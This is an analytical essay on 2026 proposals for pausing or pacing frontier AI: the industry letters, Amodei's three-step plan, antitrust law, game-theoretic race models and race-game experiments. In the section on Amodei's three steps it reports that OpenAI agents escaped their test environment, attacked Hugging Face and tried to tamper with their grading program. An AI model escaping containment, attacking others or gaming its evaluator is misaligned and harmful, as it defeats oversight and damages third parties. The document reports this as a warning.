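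In February Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause regardless of what its rivals did. In June it made a conditional offer instead, quoted by Felstead (2026) in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* Anthropic thought it "would be good for the world to have the option" to slow down or briefly pause. It said "we expect that we would" do so if other developers near the frontier verifiably did too, which is a forecast rather than a promise. Several well-funded laboratories in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions and agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides. Nobody had yet built a system for checking whether they had stopped.

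Amodei asked for less in his own essay that month, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He compared frontier models to aircraft, which need a safety certificate before they carry passengers. He proposed that outside experts test every model above a certain amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block a model's release. He thought the world might need stronger measures "perhaps relatively soon" but did not want to get ahead of the evidence. Blocking public release does little to stop a company from using a dangerous model internally to build the next one, the prospect that had led Anthropic to ask for the option of a pause.

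### What more than 1,100 employees asked for

On 28 July, 1,134 employees of the leading AI companies published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. By mid-August it had 1,376 signatories, at least a quarter of them anonymous (Deseret News, 2026). The named signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter as companies, according to the blogger thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

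*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter, described a collective-action problem. It said that companies believed they might be close to automating AI research, that progress could then outpace anyone's ability to control the results, and that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. It therefore asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development."

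The letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signatories wanted the tools for a slowdown in case one ever became necessary. This is closer to the text than the Deseret News report that they wanted slower development until people could be sure of controlling the models. The letter was easier to sign than the 2023 one because it did not require the signatories' employers to give anything up.

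The wording was broad enough for people with different views to sign, as some signatories' comments show. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was in a "deadly race" and had to coordinate to slow it down to survive. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, mentioned only a "possible need" for coordination, and wanted laboratories to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved. Christian Ryan of Anthropic, who isn't American, considered American support for the effort vital to "the liberties of the free world." Gao and Ryan might well disagree about a deal that slowed the United States and China equally.

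Schulman also valued the letter for creating common knowledge, meaning that people know something, know that others know it, and so on. In an assurance game, that could give each side more confidence in the others. But the letter showed what employees wanted, and they don't make the final decision. It was also about tools rather than stopping.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* disputes the letter's premise that the tools don't exist. It argues that the US government could already make American companies slow down, with almost no preparation, and that better tools would only make this more effective and less costly. Its simplest option is a temporary ban on improving frontier models, including those used only internally. The argument seems right for a handful of American companies that the government can inspect and punish, but it is much less clear for China, and the letter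 had asked for an international effort.

### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) went further and called for a slowdown to begin, for two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. Second, in July about 1,200 OpenAI agents had escaped the isolated environment where the company was testing them. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and they tried to tamper with the program grading their work. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet.

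He also explained why he had not wanted a pause in 2023. The models of that time, he said, were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own, so studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026, he thought, researchers could learn a great deal from the models they had, and an extra year or two might greatly reduce the danger. This is a good reason to value time more than in 2023, but it doesn't answer the objections he had raised in 2025, because the adversaries and the capital both remained.

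Amodei's answer to those was to ask for something milder than a pause, in three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer gives a team from an outside body, such as METR, the kind of access that an employee has. The team checks whether the company follows its own safety rules, reports incidents and examines how it trains its models. Anthropic committed to this step immediately, without waiting for anyone else.
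2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The first step addresses Hassabis's question about who would have monitored the 2023 pause. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026) replies in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors matter because the government can punish a bank that ignores them. METR could report that Anthropic had broken a rule, but could not fine the company. A reliable report would still be useful to rivals who had promised to stop only if Anthropic did.

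For the third step, Amodei listed four kinds of agreement from easiest to hardest, the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* reports. The first would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. The second would have models tested before release, possibly through a global standards body. The third would set a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, and the fourth would substantially limit the overall pace of development or even pause it. He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side with a deterrent. He argued that a country would lose little of its advantage by going from extremely fast to somewhat fast.

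The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* objects that nothing can measure a rate of self-improvement from outside, the way satellites can count missiles. It also sees a tension in asking the United States to slow down while widening its lead over China through chip controls and protection against model theft. It argues that the essay describes the case Roussel and colleagues call subversion, where only the leader pauses, and discusses chips much more than sharing the evidence of danger that might persuade Beijing to join.

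The two aims are compatible if the American companies use their lead to slow down. Suppose they are 12 months ahead and halve their speed, while the Chinese companies carry on as before. The Chinese companies catch up after two years, during which the Americans do work that would have taken them one year at full speed. The slowdown gives the Americans 12 extra months, the same as their lead. A gentler slowdown would last longer but give them the same 12 months. So if China did not slow down, the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for would require a lead of the same length, and would use all of it. Measures to hold China back could lengthen that time, but they also give China a reason to distrust any agreement he might offer it later.

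### Support for different things

Altman, Musk and Hassabis supported Amodei's essay within about two days. Altman promised that OpenAI would also take in evaluators, and wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness." He added that progress would still be rapid, though slower than it could be. Musk posted "Dario is right." According to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development*, Hassabis thought the essay pointed towards the right path but its details needed work, and he linked it to Google DeepMind's proposal for an industry standards body.

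Musk soon added that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public (Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). That would protect people from misuse of the newest models, but it would not address Amodei's first worry, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were also mostly running a model that OpenAI had not released.

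Three days after the essay appeared, Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. On this view, each company can judge for itself when a model needs more work. That may be enough for a flaw that mainly harms the company's own customers, but each company would still have to consider how far its rivals would advance during a delay. Meta's chief scientist had signed the July letter, which said that competitive pressure made it hard for a company to slow down alone.

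### Why didn't they just agree?

In 2026, a user of an online forum asked why a pause should be hard to arrange. Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei had all said that AI posed an enormous danger. The user described them as rich, clever and well connected, and noted that Hassabis had been a world team champion at Diplomacy, a board game about making and breaking alliances. If the four wanted to pause, could they really not win over the other people they needed, or work out how to check on one another? The user also asked whether any of them had tried to call Xi Jinping, if he was the problem.

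Several readers replied that Altman, Amodei and Hassabis can direct thousands of researchers and billions of dollars only while investors, staff or a parent company believe they are making progress. Musk owns more of his company, but he too needs capital from people who expect growth. In January 2026 his company raised $20 billion to build more infrastructure and develop its AI.

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Within five days it had to take him back, after most of the staff threatened to leave and investors pressed for his return. Staff and investors who can restore a chief executive against the board's wishes could probably also obstruct one who tried to stop the company's main work.

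The evidence of 2026 gives less support to the idea that the main obstacle to a slowdown is company heads' dependence on staff and investors. More than a thousand employees asked for a way to slow down, so staff were not simply an obstacle. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading when Amodei announced a short waiting period in November, according to *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026). One morning's trading is weak evidence, and investors might react differently to a real pause, but they did not punish this small delay. Zuckerberg, who controls a majority of the votes at Meta and can't easily be dismissed, was the one who saw no need for a joint slowdown. If dependence on others were the main obstacle, he should have found it easier than the other heads to agree.

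Another explanation is that each man trusts himself more than his rivals. Suppose each of two companies thinks its own AI would have a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster and the other's a 30 per cent chance. A company that stops alone expects its rival to finish, at a risk of 30 per cent. If it races and has an even chance of winning, it expects a risk of 20 per cent. Each concludes that it makes the world safer by racing, although they can't both be more careful than the other. If racing makes both companies hastier and adds more than 10 percentage points to each risk, stopping alone would be safer even by the company's own estimates.

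Their history gives them reasons to distrust each other. Musk founded OpenAI with Altman and others, left, and later sued it. Amodei left OpenAI to start Anthropic. One reply to the post said that Musk had already tried making a deal with Altman. A company's greater trust in itself than in its rivals helps explain why it won't stop alone, since that would leave the work to companies it considers less careful. But it is a much weaker explanation for refusing to stop together, because a verified joint pause would stop those companies too.

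A joint pause would fail even then only if the companies wanted victory more than safety. In an example from the same discussion, two companies can either share the world's resources equally or race, with a 49 per cent chance each of getting everything and a 2 per cent chance of destroying the world. Racing is the better choice only for a company that values having everything at slightly more than twice as much as having half. Most people value a second fortune less than the first, but a company that thinks it can't safely coexist with its rival might not. If both companies felt that way, the game would be a deadlock.

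The most cynical critics doubted that the fear was real. They suggested that when a company warns that its product could destroy the world, investors mostly conclude that the product is powerful. Karpf noted that Amodei was very concerned about AI, but not enough to delay Anthropic's share offering. Anthropic went public that autumn. OpenAI said it would not offer shares in 2026 while it continued its safety work.

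The fear probably wasn't invented to sell shares. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalls working on AI's risks in 2016, long before he had a company to promote. But a sincere fear can still matter less to an executive than a share offering, and he can persuade himself that his company needs the money to be a force for caution. Outsiders can judge sincerity better by what an executive gives up. Admitting evaluators was a modest sign of it, because it meant giving up some secrecy but no lead over competitors.

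One reader thought a slowdown only required the people in charge to be more afraid. The timing of the essay fits this view, since Amodei called for a slowdown only after the attack on Hugging Face.

### Would a pause be illegal?

Even executives who wanted to agree to a pause would need legal advice, because the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, but they automatically treat a few kinds as illegal, including most agreements between competitors to limit output. Felstead explains that a joint pause takes the form of an agreement among competitors to stop developing and selling products.

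A court willing to weigh benefits and harms might still reject safety as a justification. An engineers' association once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court called this a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act." A court might be more sympathetic when the danger is a global catastrophe. But a company that lost could owe three times the damages it had caused, and state attorneys general could sue even if the federal government chose not to.

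Felstead applies the law to a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses work on it and tells the others, who pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves:

| Version | What binds the companies | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
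| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure only | Low, because there is no agreement |
| A common auditor | Each company's separate contract with an auditor, who runs the tests and calls the pauses | Moderate, because the contracts together still work like a joint limit |
| A formal agreement | The companies' promises to one another | High, because a court may treat it as a plain limit on output |

The features that make a pause credible, such as firm commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating, would also prove an illegal agreement. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* adds that existing exemptions, such as the one for joint research ventures, give only partial protection.

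*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Amodei asked for a waiver that would let competing laboratories discuss joint limits. Altman said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or legislation before addressing safety. He was right about measures a company can take alone, such as evaluators, but his remark doesn't show that companies could safely sign a joint limit.

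Antitrust law therefore seriously hinders a private deal, but it's a poor reason for the companies to do nothing. Congress could remove most of the problem by ordering them to stop at a stated danger level, because companies that stop to obey a law aren't conspiring. Antitrust law doesn't prevent the companies from asking Congress for such an order.

### Who gains from a slowdown?

A company that leads the race has a reason to want everyone to slow down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was winning when its head called for pacing, and argues that the industry shouldn't regulate itself. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, predicts that the rules will burden newcomers who can't afford to comply and threaten developers of open models, which anyone can download and run. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI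 Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse."

Some of the criticism came from competitors. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to rules written by "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver." Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The New Indian Express answers with the economist George Stigler's 1971 argument that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. An established company may welcome a costly rule if it costs its rivals more.

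The best reply is that Amodei's preferred rules would mainly restrict the leading companies. His June proposal covers only models above a threshold of computing power, which most start-ups never reach. In his September essay, he says the most effective way to pace development is to regulate all American frontier developers, because a law also covers companies that won't cooperate. He would pursue voluntary agreements in the meantime, since laws take time. Slowing the most advanced work would also let other companies catch up, and a leader that cared only about its lead would be unlikely to want that.

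This reply works better for some versions of the plan than for others. If the law sets a ceiling and laggards may continue up to it, the leaders lose ground. If every company must slow down in proportion, the leaders keep their places and save money on training, while a well-funded newcomer can't overtake them. If the companies write the limits themselves, they are likely to choose the second kind. Karpf's and Gomez's objections are therefore strong against a private agreement under a waiver, but much weaker against a public law with a high threshold. The American Conservative opposes that kind of law too, but offers no other way to deal with the danger if the danger is real.

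The charge also undercuts the claim that a pause is unachievable. If slowing down together would make the leading companies richer, they have a selfish reason to want an agreement, and critics of the plan should expect them to seek one. They would still face the problems Olson described in cartels, and Meta or a Chinese company would be the likely holdouts.

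## When would rivals stop together? Models and experiments of 2026

Amodei and Hassabis have said they would prefer a joint pause. In *Racing to Ruin* (July 2026), Fudenberg and Koh, economists at MIT and Columbia, ask why such a pause is so hard to arrange and what it would take. In the early race models, each team chose its precautions once. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two companies decide from moment to moment whether to continue, and each can react when the other stops.

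### How far two rivals go before they stop

Both companies advance at the same speed until they stop, and a company that has stopped cannot start again. A company's profit rises as its own technology improves and falls as its rival's does. Development also carries a hazard rate, *λ*, which is the chance per unit of time of a disaster that permanently ends both companies' profits, given that none has happened yet. A hazard of 0.1 a year means about a 10 per cent chance of disaster within the year, and a hazard of 1 means about 63 per cent. The hazard depends on how advanced the leading company is. It comes from developing the technology, not using it, so once both companies have stopped, the danger is over and they keep earning from what they have built.

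Suppose the two are level, and one considers going slightly further while the other stays put. That would raise all its future profits by some proportion, but it might also lose all of them. It should therefore go on while

∂ log *π*(*x*, *y*)/∂*x* > *λ*(*x*)

where *π* is its profit, *x* its own level of technology and *y* its rival's. The left side is the proportional gain in profit from advancing. If that gain is 80 per cent a year, the company should go on until the hazard reaches 0.8 a year. Its patience makes no difference to this rule, because the gain and the loss both apply to the whole stream of future profits.

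In one of the paper's examples, the companies compete for shares of a growing prize. If its unit of time is a year, advancing raises a company's profit by 30 per cent a year through the larger prize and by another 50 per cent through the share it takes from its rival. The hazard starts at 0.2 and grows exponentially at a rate of 0.4 a year. The race then passes through all three of the games in the payoff tables:

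- For about the first year, the hazard is below 0.3 and both companies do better if both go on. This is a deadlock.
- From then until about three and a half years, both would be better off if both stopped, but each still gains by going on. This is a prisoner's dilemma.
- After that, the hazard is above 0.8 and each company would rather stop if the other does. This is an assurance game.

If each company sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past the start of the third stage. At that point, a company whose rival has stopped would rather stop too. Each therefore knows that stopping will end the race, which it prefers to going on. Fudenberg and Koh note that the argument extends to more than two companies. The last one still racing would rather stop, so the one before it can safely stop, and so on back to the first.

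But a race that ends isn't necessarily safe. In the example, the chance that the disaster has already happened is 22 per cent after one year, when a joint stop would have been best for both companies, and 78 per cent after three and a half years. The companies can't agree to stop together before then, because each would gain by going on for a while after the other had stopped for good. If they could start again, Fudenberg and Koh expect that the threat of resuming could sustain an earlier joint stop, though it could also keep a race going past the limit that applies when stopping is permanent.

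### When news of a stop arrives late

The limit on the race depends on each company learning quickly that the other has stopped. If the news takes a long time, a company that stops first loses customers to its rival, while the rival's work still threatens them both. It may do better to keep racing, and its rival may reason the same way.

In the paper's simpler example, both companies already want a joint stop. The hazard is a constant 1 a year. A year of progress raises a company's own profit by 50 per cent and lowers its rival's by 25 per cent, and the companies discount future profits at 10 per cent a year. The table compares this example with a milder case, calculated from the same formulas, in which the hazard is 0.6, the discount rate is 30 per cent and a year of progress lowers the rival's profit by 30 per cent. The rival stops as soon as it learns that the first company has stopped.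 Values are in years of current profit.

| What happens | Value to the first company, hazard 1 | Value to the first company, hazard 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop at once | 10 | 3.3 |
| It stops first, and the news takes a month on average | 9.1 | 3.1 |
| It stops first, and the news takes a year | 4.7 | 2.0 |
| It stops first, and the news takes five years | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| It stops first, and the news takes 20 years | 1.1 | 0.9 |
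| Both race until disaster | 1.2 | 1.4 |

If the news takes more than 15 years in the first case, or more than about 2.7 years in the second, endless racing becomes self-enforcing because neither company can gain by being the first to stop. Both may then race until disaster is certain, although stopping together is still an equilibrium.

When the news travels faster than this, both companies eventually stop in every equilibrium in these examples. Each would still prefer to stop second, because the second to stop gains a small lead before the news arrives, so each may wait for the other to stop first. Under fairly general conditions, the average wait shrinks roughly in line with the time the news takes to arrive.

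Most proposed inspections, including those described earlier, are designed to catch cheats. A company that wants to stop also needs a way to prove quickly that it has stopped. In the model, the signal that a rival has stopped is always right. A company's own announcement would be much weaker evidence, because a company that meant to continue could make the same one.

### When a rival might never stop

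Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each company may be facing a "crazy type" that never stops. A sane company head who thought the danger was imaginary would behave the same way, and so would a deadlocked government.

There are two ways to stop in this version of the model. One company can stop first and hope the other follows, or both can stop on an agreed date without yet knowing whether the other has done so. In the usual case, an agreed date requires less trust, and there are three zones:

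- **Low trust.** Neither method works. Every equilibrium is a race that continues until disaster.
- **Medium trust.** Rational companies can stop together on an agreed date, but neither will go first. Endless racing is also an equilibrium.
- **High trust.** Going first is worth the gamble, so two rational companies are less likely to race for ever. If the odds that a rival is rational are twice the level at which going first becomes worthwhile, the chance of an endless race is at most one in four. If they are ten times that level, it is at most one in a hundred.

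Faster detection makes it easier for a company to stop first, because a rational rival follows sooner. But it can undermine an agreement to stop on a set date. If a company needs years to learn whether its rival has stopped, racing until it finds out carries a large risk of disaster, so it may as well stop on time. If it needs only one year, waiting becomes tempting, and the companies can both be tempted, in which case neither stops.

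In the example with a hazard of 1, suppose each company thinks there is an 8 per cent chance that the other is rational. If the news takes more than about 2.3 years, they can still stop on an agreed date. If it takes between seven months and 2.3 years, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. If it takes less than seven months, going first becomes worthwhile. Replacing very slow inspection with moderately slow inspection could therefore make things worse, but this is a poor argument against inspectors who can report within weeks.

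An 8 per cent chance that its rival is rational is enough for a company to stop first here only because racing is so dangerous that the company loses little by trusting its rival. In the milder case, the company must be much surer. The table shows how sure a company must be that its rival is rational before it will stop first.

| Average time before the rival learns of the stop | Hazard 1 | Hazard 0.6 |
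|---|---|---|
| One year | 11% | 52% |
| Six months | 8% | 38% |
| One month | 5% | 26% |

Even if news reached rivals instantly, the last figure would only fall to 24 per cent. Inspection can show a rival that a company has stopped, but it can't make the rival care that it has.

### Slowing down while safety catches up

*Racing to Ruin* allows only a permanent stop. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which the same two economists published in September 2026, is closer to what Amodei proposed that month. In its model, each company can choose any speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed) and change it at any time. Safety research and institutions advance at a fixed speed, *g*, which is below full speed. There is no danger while the leading company is at or below the level that safety has reached. Above that level, both companies face a hazard that lasts until safety catches up, even if development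 has paused.

The simplest case starts with the two companies level with each other and with safety, and the hazard is the same however far above safety they go. A year of progress at full speed raises a company's own profit at a rate *α* and lowers its rival's at a rate *β*. When both race, the profit of each grows at *α* − *β*. The companies discount the future at a rate *r* and may lose everything at a rate *λ*. In years of current profit, racing for ever is therefore worth

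1/(*r* − *α* + *β* + *λ*)

If both instead keep pace with safety, their profits grow only *g* times as fast but they face no hazard. Pacing is worth

1/(*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*))

Pacing is worth more when the hazard *λ* is greater than (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the profit growth the companies give up by going slowly together. If *α* is 0.5, *β* is 0.3, *g* is 0.5 and *r* is 0.3, pacing is worth 5 years of profit and the threshold for *λ* is 0.1 a year.

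But racing can remain an equilibrium even when pacing would be better for both companies. Suppose a company is slightly ahead, is level with safety and expects its rival to race regardless. If the company slows to the speed of safety for a moment, it gives up profit growth of (1 − *g*)*α* and avoids the hazard *λ*. The rival's progress hurts it either way, so *β* drops out of the comparison. Slowing down alone is worthwhile only if the hazard is above (1 − *g*)*α*, or 0.25 a year in the example. A company exactly level with a racing rival has even less reason to slow down, because the rival will put them both in danger anyway.

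The paper's main theorem divides the possibilities at these two thresholds. It covers strategies that depend only on how advanced the companies and safety are.

| Hazard above the safety level | Value if both race | Value if both pace | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1, for example 0.05 | 6.7 | 5 | Racing, but not permanent pacing |
| From 0.1 to 0.25, for example 0.15 | 4 | 5 | Either racing or pacing |
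| Above 0.25, for example 0.3 | 2.5 | 5 | Pacing, but not racing at all times |

If the hazard grows as the companies get further ahead of safety, the same thresholds apply to the constant hazard that would make the losses from racing equally large.

In the middle row, a company that expects the other to race should race, although each would gain 25 per cent if both paced. They can sustain the better outcome without a court if each paces as long as the other does and races for ever after any breach. But the theorem doesn't predict which equilibrium they will reach. A public commitment by one company could matter a great deal here if the other believed it, whereas in the top row it would achieve nothing.

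The two companies can also race for so long that stopping is no longer worthwhile. If the hazard is 0.2 and they have raced for more than about 1.6 years since leaving the safety level, safety would need at least as long to catch up with them. With the example's numbers, the lost growth and continuing danger during that wait would outweigh the benefit of stopping, so in the paper's pacing equilibrium, companies that are level with each other and have gone this far keep racing.

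Faster safety work makes pacing easier to sustain. If safety advanced at 0.8 of full speed instead of 0.5, the two thresholds would fall from 0.1 and 0.25 to 0.04 and 0.1, because the companies would give up less growth by waiting for it. In Stafford and colleagues' model, by contrast, a safety advance could cause a disaster by encouraging states to use a technology sooner. The results differ because safety work in that model lowers the risk of a given deployment, while here it raises the level that companies can reach without any risk.

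*Cooperating against Catastrophe* proves that when the hazard is in the middle range and *r* + *λ* is less than *α*, both companies can earn more from an arrangement that includes taking turns at risky development than from pacing. The example with a hazard of 0.15 meets these conditions. Two companies that trusted each other completely might therefore agree on something more dangerous than pacing.

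### Models that rivals cannot see

Companies usually finish a model some time before they release it. If rivals see only released models, a company can secretly break a pacing agreement and build a lead. By the time its rival finds out and starts racing too, the lead is too large to close.

The paper extends the model to include a fixed delay between building a model and deploying it. The longest delay at which joint pacing can survive depends on the hazard. Using the same numbers as before, its formula gives these limits:

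| Hazard above the safety level | Longest delay at which pacing can hold |
|---|---|
| 0.11 | 4 months |
| 0.12 | 8 months |
| 0.15 | 1.8 years |
| 0.20 | 4.6 years |
| 0.25 or more | Any length |

Just above the lower threshold, the benefits of pacing are so small that a few months of hidden racing can outweigh them. Joint racing is also an equilibrium at every delay and level of risk, although the paper uses a weaker definition of equilibrium for this result than for its main theorem.

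The embedded evaluators that Amodei proposed could shorten the delay by telling rivals about a model before its release, but only if the evaluators reported to those rivals or to someone they trust. Reporting only to the developer's own board would not shorten it.

In this extension, an AI model creates danger only after deployment. That is probably too optimistic, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were mostly running an unreleased model. If hidden models are dangerous too, cheating is less attractive because a company that cheats endangers itself sooner, but its rivals face a risk they can't see.

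### What people did in a laboratory race

These models describe companies that calculate their best choice at every moment. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* examines how people behave when they play a race game for money. The Future of Life Institute, which wrote the 2023 pause letter, helped fund the work.

The researchers recruited 471 people through Prolific, an online platform, and 340 finished. Each played a company racing against one other person. In every round, both chose between safe development, which moved them one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and usually paid more. The race had a 20 per cent chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one, so its expected length was nine rounds. Whoever had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared them.

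The winner could then suffer a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of the winner's choices that had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. Losers kept their small earnings and faced no risk of a setback.

By the earlier arithmetic, two players who are always safe can expect 59 points each, and two who are always unsafe can expect 68(1 − *p*) each, where *p* is the maximum risk. Two always-unsafe players therefore do worse than two always-safe ones once *p* exceeds about 13 per cent. In the 10 per cent group, an always-unsafe pair could expect 61 points each, slightly more than an always-safe pair, but in the other groups they could expect only 27 and 7.

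Even at the highest risk, though, a little cheating raised a player's average score considerably. In a nine-round race against someone who is always safe, a single unsafe choice wins the whole prize. In the 90 per cent group, that choice carries only a 10 per cent risk of a setback and brings 99 points on average instead of 59.

From the second round on, people in the 10 per cent group chose unsafe development 64 per cent of the time, compared with about 56 per cent in both the 60 and 90 per cent groups. People were no more careful at 90 per cent than at 60, although the researchers had predicted they would be. A test of people's general willingness to gamble did not predict how they would play. The 10 per cent group was added later, and its difference from the other two is only just statistically significant in the main sample.

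The opponent's previous move mattered more. The odds that a player would choose unsafe development were about 2.3 times as high after the opponent had done so. This fits an assurance game, but it could also be retaliation or imitation.

The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players in a pair had just played safe, each step of a player's lead was associated with about 26 per cent lower odds of an unsafe choice. This result is barely significant, and it loses significance if the analysis leaves out how people played in the first round. Among people who had just made an unsafe choice, those who were ahead were, if anything, more likely to make another. The researchers found these patterns after their original predictions had failed, and they acknowledge that the patterns don't establish cause and effect.

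The experiment also provides little direct evidence about a pause. Players could not stop, talk to each other or sign an agreement, and a setback hurt only the winner. All of them faced a rival, so the results can't show how much more safely they would have played without one. But the results suggest that raising the danger isn't enough to make people careful. Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 per cent made no visible difference to players' choices, while a rival's last move did.

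### The same race played by language models

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had AI language models play the same game and compared seven models with the human players over the first five rounds. Both researchers from the human experiment were co-authors, and one of them, The Anh Han, helped to lead the study.

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
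| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

The averages don't show how differently individual players behaved. Claude Opus 5 played unsafely almost every time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent and almost never when it was 90 per cent. This is close to the strategy with the highest expected payoff for two players who make the same choices, and very unlike how the humans played. GPT-5-nano was cautious nearly all the time. Human players varied much more among themselves than most of the models did.

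The models' choices also depended heavily on their instructions. Telling a model that it represented a risk-loving executive instead of a very cautious one raised its share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. The unsafe share did not rise steadily as competitors joined. With three, four and five players, it was 16, 27 and 22 per cent for GPT-5-nano, and 84, 87 and 84 per cent for GPT-5.4-nano. Pham and colleagues warn that adding players also changed the payoffs and the length of the instructions.

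It is unclear how well the models understood the game. In a separate check, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22 per cent of the time and the expected payoff 17 per cent of the time. The seven models in the table did not take this test and may well have done better. Even so, the game results are poor evidence of how an AI company's managers, or an AI system advising them, would behave. They mostly show that a model's caution in a game like this can depend on a sentence in its instructions.

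### When the assumptions fail

Fudenberg and Koh's models both have two companies, but the real race has more. Trust is harder to establish among more companies, because the danger continues if even one rival never stops. Suppose a company needs to be 52 per cent sure that the race will end if it stops, as in the milder case with a one-year delay. If it has four rivals that decide independently, it must be about 85 per cent sure that each one would stop too. This estimate is rough, since the payoffs would also change with more companies.

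The companies in the models also know the hazard and agree on it. If two companies in the pacing example disagreed, one that put the hazard at 0.05 a year would value a joint race at 6.7 years of profit and joint pacing at 5, so it would reject an agreement to pace even with perfect inspection. A rival that put the hazard at 0.3 would value the race at only 2.5 and would strongly favor the agreement. Evidence about the hazard would do more to help them agree than evidence about each other's conduct would.

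They would also need to know the safety level, since pacing means staying exactly at it. In practice, nobody can identify the most capable model that is still safe. A company that overestimates the safety level by a few months will think it is pacing when it is already taking a risk.

Whether companies stop also depends on whether the danger outlasts development. In *Racing to Ruin*, the danger ends when development does. If finished models remain dangerous, Fudenberg and Koh find that companies respond to how fast the danger is growing instead of how large it is. They then decide whether to stop by comparing the gain from advancing with *λ*′/(*r* + *λ*), where *λ*′ is the rate at which the hazard grows. In the earlier example of companies competing for shares of a prize, this figure never exceeds 0.4, while the gain for two level rivals is always 0.8, so they would never stop. A higher level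 of danger can prolong the race, because companies that already expect to lose everything have less to protect.

Finally, the companies tolerate such extreme risks because they care only about profit, and a disaster costs them only their own future earnings. In the example, pacing first becomes worthwhile at a hazard of 0.1 a year, which adds up to a 63 per cent chance of disaster over ten years. Two profit-seeking companies that expected a 10 per cent chance over the same decade would put the hazard at only about 0.01 a year, and on these numbers they would race.

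*Cooperating against Catastrophe* notes that pacing would be easier to sustain if companies counted the losses to everyone else. In the example, at a hazard of 0.01, racing brings a company about 4.1 more years of current profit than pacing does, and the chance of a disaster, discounted for time, is about 3.2 per cent. Joint pacing is therefore better for the company if it counts the harm to others as more than about 127 years of its current profit. For a company that earns $10 billion a year, that is $1.27 trillion, which is small compared with the harm from a catastrophe that could kill millions of people. A law that made companies liable for even part of that harm could bring them closer to wanting a pause, but only if they expected to survive the disaster and have the money to pay.

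## Governments decline to slow down and companies delay on their own, July to December 2026

A law that made companies pay for the risks they run, or limited how fast they develop AI, would need a government willing to pass it. In autumn 2026, the American and Chinese governments both declined to slow down, but a few companies stopped some of their work on their own.

### The answers from Washington and Beijing

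Within two days of Amodei's September essay, Trump replied that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT," Axios reported. Later that month, he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to CBS News and the Associated Press.

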